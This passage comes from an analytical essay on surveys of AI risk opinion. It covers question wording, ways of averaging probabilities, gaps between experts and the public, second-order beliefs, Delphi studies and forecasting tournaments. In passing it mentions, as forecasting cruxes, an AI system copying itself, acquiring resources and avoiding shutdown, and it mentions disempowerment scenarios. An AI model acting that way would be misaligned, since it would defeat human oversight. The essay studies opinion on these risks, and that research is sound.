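News coverage can also change the details of an estimate. The Los Angeles Times quoted Hubinger correctly in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but wrote in the article's summary that "researchers" saw a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade". This attributed one man's estimate to several people, and many readers would take the deadline to be about 2030 instead of 2036.

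Estimates of AI risk depend on which event the question describes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in an MIT study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single hurricane can cause. IDM also mentions an earlier FRI tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The experts in the two studies could agree completely, since they were asked about different events.

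### One answer, several beliefs

"Extinction" has a fairly clear meaning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as no living humans remaining, and points out that the collapse of civilisation would not be enough to cause it. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so something else would have to kill the survivors.

"Disempowerment" is much vaguer, even to specialists. One respondent in the survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another excluded cases in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values. A third wondered how much control most of us have over our own time even now.

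Suppose two attendees both see a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that humanity hands over to AI successors with human values. If only one of them counts the handover as disempowerment, that one will answer 40% and the other 10%, and a reader will wrongly think they disagree. Conversely, two people may both answer 25% when one is thinking of everyone dying and the other is thinking of humans living comfortably with no say in how the world is run.

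AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. It admits that it doesn't know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that respondents' written comments suggest the share may be low. Asking about extinction and these other outcomes in separate questions would show how large the share is.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement causes similar problems. In 2023, many prominent researchers signed a statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Someone could reject this statement because they think AI can't cause extinction. Someone else might consider extinction possible but think nuclear war deserves more attention, and a third person might want a ban on advanced AI and find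 "mitigating" too weak. A survey that recorded only "disagree" would not distinguish between them. Surveyors can ask for reasons, but people don't always know why they hold a view, and some will make up a plausible reason.

Researchers can check in advance whether people understand a term the same way. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* (Segalowitz, Doucerain and colleagues, 2016) asked 69 English speakers in Australia to compare pairs of medical opinions that differed only in one word, such as "possibly" or "presumably", and say how different they were. Cultural consensus analysis showed that the speakers largely agreed about how the words relate to one another. A similar study could show respondents pairs of AI futures and ask which ones count as disempowerment. If the answers didn't fit a single answer key, the surveyors would know to replace the word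 "disempowerment".

### Averaging 1%, 10% and 50%

Suppose three researchers understand the question the same way and put the risk at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is about 20.3%, and their median is 10%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and the cube root of that is about 1/9.62. This converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + 9.62), or 9.4%.

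The three averages react differently when one researcher changes her mind:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 0%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean is the risk you would face if you picked one of the three researchers at random and that person turned out to be right about the probability. High estimates dominate it, and it hardly changes if the most optimistic person says 0.1% instead of 1%. The median is the middle person's estimate, regardless of how far away the others are. The geometric mean of odds is the point where the estimates balance if every doubling of the odds counts equally. Changing an estimate from 1% to 0.1% can therefore lower it substantially, which makes sense only if people who give such low numbers really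 mean them.

The geometric mean of odds is the average most affected when people overstate very small probabilities. If 25 out of 100 researchers say 1% but believe the risk is one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by a quarter of a percentage point and leave a median of 10% unchanged. The geometric mean of odds would fall to about a tenth of its previous value.

A single answer of 0% also makes this average zero, so Adamczewski couldn't use it for the 2023 dates. He tried replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, he got roughly the ordinary mean. He considered these limits far too strict, since AI Impacts had asked people to name years for probabilities of 10% and 90%.

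The mean is a worse summary when the answers are years. When respondents named a year for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median was 70 years away, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

None of these averages measures consensus, because close answers and scattered ones can have the same average, as in the earlier example of groups A and B, which had the same median. Adamczewski found that the probabilities given for the full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters like group B's, one near 0% and the other near 100%. He found no such split for tasks.

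Adamczewski nevertheless recommends one headline result that combines tasks and occupations, because readers will remember only one number and may otherwise choose the one that suits them. His combined median forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also reports that the middle half of respondents' forecasts for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Adamczewski's point about how readers behave is a good one, but combining the questions mixes the spread caused by disagreement with the spread caused by people answering different questions. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. Researchers do disagree, though, even when they answer the same question. When respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

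### What a report needs to publish

A reader can't interpret an average without the exact question, including its definitions, its deadline and anything respondents had to assume. For example, FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that FRI had reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Critics could find the error because the report included the original question, and FRI then corrected the wording, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

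If surveyors use several wordings, they should publish the results for each one, along with the number of people who saw it and the order of the questions. Readers also need to know whether respondents could type any number or had to choose from a list, and which examples they saw before answering.

The full distribution of answers matters more than the choice of average because it shows clusters, rounding and the share of people at 0% or 1%, which no average shows. Surveyors who change answers before averaging, for instance by replacing zeros, should report the result with and without the change. Publishing the anonymous raw answers is better still. Adamczewski released the 2023 data and his code, so readers can calculate a different average.

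## How far apart are developers and the public?

Because wording alone can move a forecast by decades, we can measure the gap between developers and the public only by asking both groups the same questions. Three studies have done this, but none reports results for lab staff separately. Their "experts" and "practitioners" include both AI researchers and other professionals who work with or study AI.

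### Experts and the public in the United States

The largest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
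| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

"Very concerned" includes people who said "extremely". Developers and the public differ most about the good that AI will do, and hardly differ on several specific harms.

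The public and experts also agree on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Similar shares, 59% of the public and 55% of experts, had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But among experts, the share was 60% at universities and 39% at private companies, so only the university experts were close to the public on this question.

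Pew Research Center compiled its list of experts from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS, but also a finance summit in New York and a conference on fairness and accountability. Pew e-mailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. The first invitations got few replies, so Pew rewrote them to emphasise the topic and, after a trial, offered a $25 gift card. The gift card probably reduced non-response bias, but the new emphasis may have attracted people with strong views.

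The public sample has an even lower response rate, only 3% if we count everyone who declined to join the survey panel or later left it. The bounds on non-response bias are therefore wider for the public than for the experts, but the actual bias is probably smaller. The panel recruited people from random addresses to answer surveys on many subjects, so their views on AI are unlikely to have had much effect on whether they joined. The organisation also weighted their answers to match the US population. It couldn't do this for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of the whole expert population.

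A third of the public were unsure whether AI would harm or benefit them, compared with 9% of experts. Leaving out unsure respondents only reduces the gap on personal benefit from 52 points to 48. The gap falls more, from 33 points to 24, on whether the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well.

A newer survey, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), found that about half of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. It covered only the public, so it can't show whether the gap between developers and the public has changed.

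### Gaps and overlap

Whether a gap between two averages is large depends on how much people differ within each group. Suppose expert and public views each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The two curves then overlap by 80%. In general, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

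If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average would have the higher score only 64% of the time. If the groups were equally large, group membership would account for about 6% of the variation in people's views. In a large survey, this gap would easily be statistically significant, which means only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

When people choose between categories, we can calculate the overlap without assuming a bell curve, by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each category. These are the answers about AI's effect on the US, from Pew Research Center:

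| Expected effect | Experts | Public | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 17% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% | 6% |

The overlap is 61%, compared with 48% for personal benefit and 64% for excitement and concern. These figures are maximums because this table merges "very" and "somewhat" positive, which can raise the overlap but never lower it. The gaps are clearly wider than half a standard deviation. Even so, the public is divided rather than united against the experts, as the four groups found by Gürkan and Suchow also suggest.

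### A more pessimistic group of practitioners

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the 2025 survey responses of 76 practitioners from universities and industry with those of 212 members of the public. Most respondents were from Europe. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university e-mail lists, industry contacts, social media and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires.

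Loakman and Lin think the panel used in the American comparison caused substantial response bias. Their own sample could have more of this bias, because anyone who saw the link could choose whether to respond based on their interest in the subject.

The questionnaire had seven questions on AI with answers from 1 to 5, where higher numbers are more favourable to AI:

| Question | Practitioners' mean | Public's mean | Chance that a practitioner answers higher |
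|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI be creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 | 73% |
| How does AI affect society now? | 2.54 | 1.60 | 71% |
| Can AI generate art? | 2.49 | 1.61 | 66% |
| How will AI affect society in the long term? | 2.57 | 1.77 | 66% |
| Can AI think and be conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 | 65% |
| May companies train on public data without explicit consent? | 2.21 | 1.39 | 63% |
| Will AI ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 | 62% |

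The last column comes from the study's significance tests, which compare every practitioner with every member of the public, for a total of 76 × 212 = 16,112 pairs. On creativity, the practitioner gave the higher answer in 11,738 pairs, or 73%, counting each tie as half a pair. A result of 50% means no difference, and 64% corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation. Most of the gaps are about that size, and the top two are closer to 0.8 standard deviations.

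Both groups averaged below the midpoint of the scale on every question. 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public expected AI's long-term effect on society to be positive, while 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected it to be negative. The two groups' answers to this question overlap by about 74%. Both groups were most concerned about the reliability of information, and most people in each opposed training AI on public data without consent.

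The share of optimists is 23 points lower among these practitioners than among the American experts. Loakman and Lin's own survey found a gap of the same size between practitioners and the public. The questions differed, since one asked about the United States over 20 years and the other about society over roughly ten. But the comparison suggests that how experts are recruited can change the result as much as the difference between experts and the public does.

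### Weighing risk against benefit

People can disagree about AI because they expect different risks and benefits, or because they weigh them differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*. They recruited 119 academics, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 German adults. Only 57 of the academics called themselves experts or recognised authorities on AI, while the other 62 described their knowledge as basic or well-informed.

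Participants read short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Rating | Academics | Public | Gap in standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
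| Likelihood | 25 | 13 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Risk | 19 | 35 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 | 0.64 | 75% |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 | 0.45 | 82% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's significance tests and assume bell curves. Using the standard deviations that Brauner and colleagues report would make the gaps look only about half as large. But those standard deviations seem to describe single ratings, which vary much more than a person's average over 15 scenarios.

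To find out how people weighed risk against benefit, Brauner and colleagues fitted a formula to each group's averages:

- Academics: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two academics see the same benefit but one rates the risk 10 points higher, that person's overall rating will be about 2 points lower. Among the public, it will be 3.6 points lower. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for academics and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

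Academics rate AI more favourably than the public because they see more benefit and less risk, not because of this difference in weighting. If we put the academics' average risk and benefit into the public's formula, the overall value is about 0, slightly higher than the −4 they actually gave. If we put the public's averages into the academics' formula, it is −20, which is what the public gave. Under the public's formula, the groups are 20 points apart, and the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 14 of those points.

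The evidence that academics discount risk also depends on comparing people rather than scenarios. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios, an extra point of risk lowered a scenario's value by nearly as much among academics (0.48 points) as among the public (0.50 points).

Academics and the public largely agreed on which scenarios were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 for overall value. A high correlation doesn't mean that their ratings were equally high, though. Both groups rated likelihood on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" without any percentages, so we can't convert the ratings into probabilities. On average, academics rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" within ten years at −76, while the public rated it at −20. The public also thought it more likely that humans would lose control of AI, at +18 compared with −24 among academics. Only about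 25 academics rated each scenario, so their averages are imprecise, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

### Does a question measure the same thing in both groups?

Academics gave the destruction of humanity a personal risk rating of 31, lower than their rating for AI that writes scientific articles (42) and less than half their rating for AI that writes news (70). The public gave it 42, well below their 65 for AI that administers justice. Presumably many people took likelihood into account and gave a low rating to a catastrophe they considered improbable. The gap between the two groups' risk ratings may therefore partly reflect the gap between their likelihood ratings.

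A question has measurement invariance if people with the same belief give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians often write the expected answer as

τ + λθ,

where θ is the strength of the belief, λ is how much the answer rises with it, and τ is the starting point. To compare two groups' averages, we need both τ and λ to be the same in each. Suppose experts and the public are equally worried about AI, with θ = 2 and λ = 1, but τ is 0.5 for experts and 1 for the public, perhaps because experts reserve "very worried" for worse problems. The experts will average 2.5 and the public 3, and a reader will see a difference in worry that doesn't exist. If only λ is the same, researchers can still compare how worry rises or falls with something else, such as income, but not how worried the groups are.

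Researchers can test for invariance when they have several questions about the same belief. They fit one model in which each question has the same τ and λ in both groups, and another in which these can differ. If the second fits much better, at least one question works differently in the two groups. Researchers with only one question have nothing to compare it with, but they can also ask everyone to rate the same imaginary person. If experts call her "somewhat concerned" and the public calls her "very concerned", the two groups use the scale differently, and the researchers can correct for it.

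There are reasons to doubt invariance in all three studies. Brauner and colleagues questioned academics in English and the public in German. In Loakman and Lin's survey, the widest gap was on whether AI can be creative. They suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creativity, so the groups could answer differently even if they agree about what AI does.

Experts and the public may mean different things by "AI". Pew Research Center found that 79% of experts thought people in the US interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. Experts may be thinking of spam filters and film recommendations, which many people wouldn't call AI. If so, the two groups had different technologies in mind when asked about "the increased use of AI in daily life".

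### Users of AI

In August 2024, a third of US adults had used a chatbot, compared with 98% of AI experts. Among the adults who had used one, 33% found chatbots extremely or very helpful and 21% found them not too or not at all helpful. Among the experts who had, the figures were 61% and 9%. The difference in opinion is therefore not only due to more experts having used chatbots, though experts may also use them more often or for more suitable tasks.

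A survey of AI users can give a very different result from a survey of the public. Suppose a third of adults use AI, and 40% of them expect it to do the country good, compared with 5% of other adults. The figure would be 40% in a survey of users but about 17% in a survey of all adults.

Studies by AI companies are even narrower. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users leave out people who use no AI or only a competitor's, and will tend to miss people who tried Claude and stopped using it. Such interviews can show what current users hope for and fear, but they are least likely to include people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

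### Why do the groups differ?

Demographics explain some of the gap. In the American survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, and about three quarters of the experts were men. If there had been equal numbers of men and women, the experts' total would have been about 50% instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Age can explain little of the gap, because 54% to 57% of experts were positive in every age group. Asian adults were the most optimistic group of the public in the published tables, at 31%, which is still lower than the 36% among female experts.

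Financial interest might make people at AI companies more optimistic. Among experts at private companies, 63% were positive about AI's effect on the US, compared with 55% of those at universities. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 38-point gap between university experts and the public. But university experts' careers may also depend on AI, so this comparison doesn't rule out self-interest. A better comparison group would be scientists who understand machine learning but whose jobs and grants don't depend on it. Researchers could also check whether lab staff change their forecasts after they leave the industry and sell their shares.

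Knowing more about AI could make people more or less worried about it. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more, and other research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw it as riskier. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. But this group had only about 64 people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

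People who know more about AI may have studied it because they already liked it. To separate the effect of knowledge from this self-selection, researchers can give accurate information about AI to a random half of a public sample and compare the two halves' answers. They could also survey students before they choose a subject and again some years later. If the future AI specialists were more optimistic than the other students at the start, their training can't fully explain the difference.

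Experts and the public may also have different risks in mind. In the American survey, 64% of the public but 39% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may expect new jobs to replace those that disappear, or the two groups may think of different occupations when they hear "jobs". Survey questions that name the occupation, the harm and the date leave less room for different interpretations.

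The Forecasting Research Institute puts forecasting questions to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Events will eventually show whose forecasts were closer, but the superforecasters can be a useful comparison before then because most of them have no career in AI to protect. If they read the same evidence as the experts and reached similar forecasts, financial interest would become a less convincing explanation for the experts' views. If they sided with the public, researchers would still have to find out whether the experts knew something the superforecasters didn't or were too optimistic about their own field.

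## Do people know what others believe, and does discussion bring agreement?

People act on their own beliefs and on what they think others believe. An employee who assumes her colleagues find talk of extinction absurd may keep her fears to herself, and a minister who assumes voters want AI slowed down may regulate sooner. These second-order beliefs can be wrong even when everyone answers a survey honestly, and discussion can change both kinds of belief.

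### Two ways to misjudge a group

The false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated about 33%.

When worried and unworried people give different estimates of how many in their group worry about AI, they can't both be right, but part of the gap is reasonable. Suppose someone worries about AI, knows nothing about the rest of her group, and at first considers every share of worried people from 0% to 100% equally likely. Her own case should raise her estimate from one half to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, which is the same formula Polis uses to estimate support in a group. Someone who isn't worried should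 lower his estimate to one third. So if a survey shows that worried staff expect more worry among their colleagues than other staff do, that difference alone isn't evidence of faulty reasoning. Researchers have to compare each estimate with the true share to measure its error.

Pluralistic ignorance is a different mistake, in which many people hold a view that each of them thinks is rare. One study found that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the typical student was. They could see other students drinking but couldn't see those students' doubts. Similarly, if worried staff at an AI company are reluctant to speak, each of them could think that few colleagues share their concerns.

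The two errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose 40% of a company's staff expect a catastrophe. Members of a safety chat guess that the share is 60%, and an equal number of other staff guess 20%. The average guess is 40%, which is correct, even though every individual guess is wrong. Surveyors should therefore publish each group's guesses separately.

### Predicting collective opinion

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the US public whether AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that they perceive and feel things from their own point of view. Respondents gave their own opinions and also predicted collective opinion. In May 2024, 582 researchers and 825 US adults answered. The researchers were 6.2% of the 9,407 who received an invitation, which didn't reveal the topic. They had published at the same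 six venues that AI Impacts uses.

These are the medians of what respondents themselves believed:

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |

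Both groups tended to think that people expected subjective experience in AI sooner than they actually did. But each group accurately estimated its own members' timeline when the question gave a probability and asked for a year. That format may have made guessing easier, because many people would choose a round year such as 2050 both for themselves and for others.

False consensus alone wouldn't explain why the guesses were too early. If everyone had assumed others agreed with them, the median guess would have matched the median belief. People may instead have based their guesses on the confident predictions they see in the news, though the survey can't confirm this.

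People who accurately judge what others think about machine consciousness may still misjudge how many fear extinction. The closest comparable evidence about risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity and predicted one another's forecasts. Ezra Karger and his colleagues at FRI reported that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This is consistent with the false-consensus effect, but the participants were experts and skilled forecasters, so we can't assume that lab staff make the same mistake.

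### Rewarding honest answers

Second-order beliefs can also help surveyors get honest answers. In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum. It is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody can check, such as what a person believes. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's information score is

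log₂(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

Suppose 30% of a company's staff say yes to a question, and the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for "yes" is 15%. "Yes" is twice as common as predicted, so everyone who chose it scores log₂(2), or 1 bit. If everyone predicted 15% for "yes" and 85% for "no", those who said no score log₂(0.70/0.85), or about −0.28 bits. Respondents also get a score for their predictions, which is highest when the predicted shares match the actual ones.

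The rule works because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. The worried person in the earlier example expects two thirds of the group to share her worry, but she knows unworried people expect only one third. She therefore thinks the group as a whole will underestimate how common worry is. In a large group where everyone else is honest, she can expect to gain about 0.2 bits by saying she is worried and to lose about 0.9 bits by denying it. An unworried person has the same incentive to say he isn't worried.

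Prelec's proof assumes that the group is large and that respondents want the highest expected score. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, and that people who give the same answer draw the same conclusion about the group. Under these conditions, answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else does so too. Lab staff may not meet these conditions. For example, two people who both fear a catastrophe might predict different shares of colleagues who agree with them if one works among safety researchers and the other sells cloud services.

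Small samples cause further problems. If 30% of a company's staff would say yes and a survey asks 20 staff members chosen at random, there is more than a one-in-five chance that either three or fewer, or nine or more, will say yes. If the geometric mean of the predictions is 15%, each yes answer scores 0 bits when three people say yes and about 1.6 bits when nine do, although opinion in the company is the same in both cases. One extreme prediction can also distort the scores. If nine people predict 15% and a tenth predicts 0.1%, the geometric mean falls to about 9%. If the tenth predicts 0%, the mean falls to zero and the score has no finite value.

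A few points or dollars also won't persuade someone to be honest if she thinks her answer could get her fired, so the truth serum can only supplement anonymity, not replace it.

### The Delphi method

Unlike the truth serum, the Delphi method lets experts revise their opinions after seeing what others think. They answer the same questions over several rounds and receive anonymous feedback between rounds. MIT Sloan describes the aim as moving toward clearer areas of agreement and disagreement, so a Delphi study can succeed without reaching consensus.

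The MIT study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used this method. Its definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in losses. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through invitations, referrals and a public form. Only nine of those who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, so the study provides little evidence about the views of lab staff.

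In September 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. In October and again in November, they saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other experts, and could revise their own answers. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

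The experts judged two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe within five years for some of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
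| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the result that 18 of the 24 risks have a mean estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%. That result assumes business as usual. With pragmatic measures, five risks had a mean above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Each mean comes from a group whose members, according to Saeri and colleagues, "diverge sharply" on how likely a catastrophe is. We can't add up the 18 estimates or treat them as separate chances of disaster, because one event could belong to several categories.

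### Did the experts come to agree?

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, not to the probabilities of catastrophe. The ratings were on scales from 1 to 5. For consensus, at least 90% of them had to be within one point of the median. More than 60% also had to be exactly on the median according to the main text, or more than 50% according to the supplement.

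By this standard, the experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of the difference. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which almost satisfies the requirement about exact answers. But the median can be 3 even if only a fifth chose 3 and the rest split equally between 2 and 4.

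The experts still differed widely in their main worries. When everyone could choose three of the 24 risks as top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8% of the lists, more than any other risk. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists.

The main results come from the end of the process, so they don't show whether opinions had moved closer together since September. The team's published data should make it possible to check. A fair comparison would include only the experts who completed all three rounds, because 58 of the 272 didn't. For example, if 80 people put a risk at 10% and 20 put it at 50%, the standard deviation is 16 points. If those 20 drop out, it falls to zero even though nobody has changed their mind.

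Even among those who stayed, a narrower spread could have several causes. Some may have misread a definition in September and corrected their answers later. Others may have learned something from the comments or followed the majority in the histogram. The experts could also read AI-generated summaries of the comments, so a misleading summary could have influenced many of them at once.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" the remaining disagreements. They suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI has tried this on AI risk, after a larger attempt to get two groups to persuade each other.

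### Months of argument

The 2022 persuasion tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for about four months. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams. FRI offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

The gap between the groups barely narrowed. At the end, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The Delphi results are much higher partly because, as Saeri and colleagues note, their study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the tournament set the threshold at 800 million.

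Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people's estimates must be equal if both people are perfectly rational, they start with the same prior beliefs, and their estimates are common knowledge between them. The gap between the groups in the tournament lasted, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Karger and his colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will prove them wrong for decades.

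Another explanation was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. In 2023, FRI therefore brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration. They exchanged arguments for eight weeks and looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds, which give more weight to changes in small probabilities. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

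One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point. The groups had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how much evidence someone needs to take an unprecedented danger seriously.

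The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when and how AI would cause harm.

FRI has since scored some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so. But accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to forecasts of extinction, so these results don't show which side is right about the long term.

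### An evening at Harvard

A short event can change people's views more than months of argument can, at least if they are new to the subject. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

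*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares answers from 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after a talk. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

People chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was only a move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean, which Kestin and Soares also calculated from the midpoints, rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

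Most of the change came from people who knew less about the topic:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who knew less about it tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more, so the discussion had created a difference between the groups. The fall in experts' estimates is weak evidence, however, because it came from only two people.

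The survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker or no speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after a talk about the danger.

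### Persuasion or conformity?

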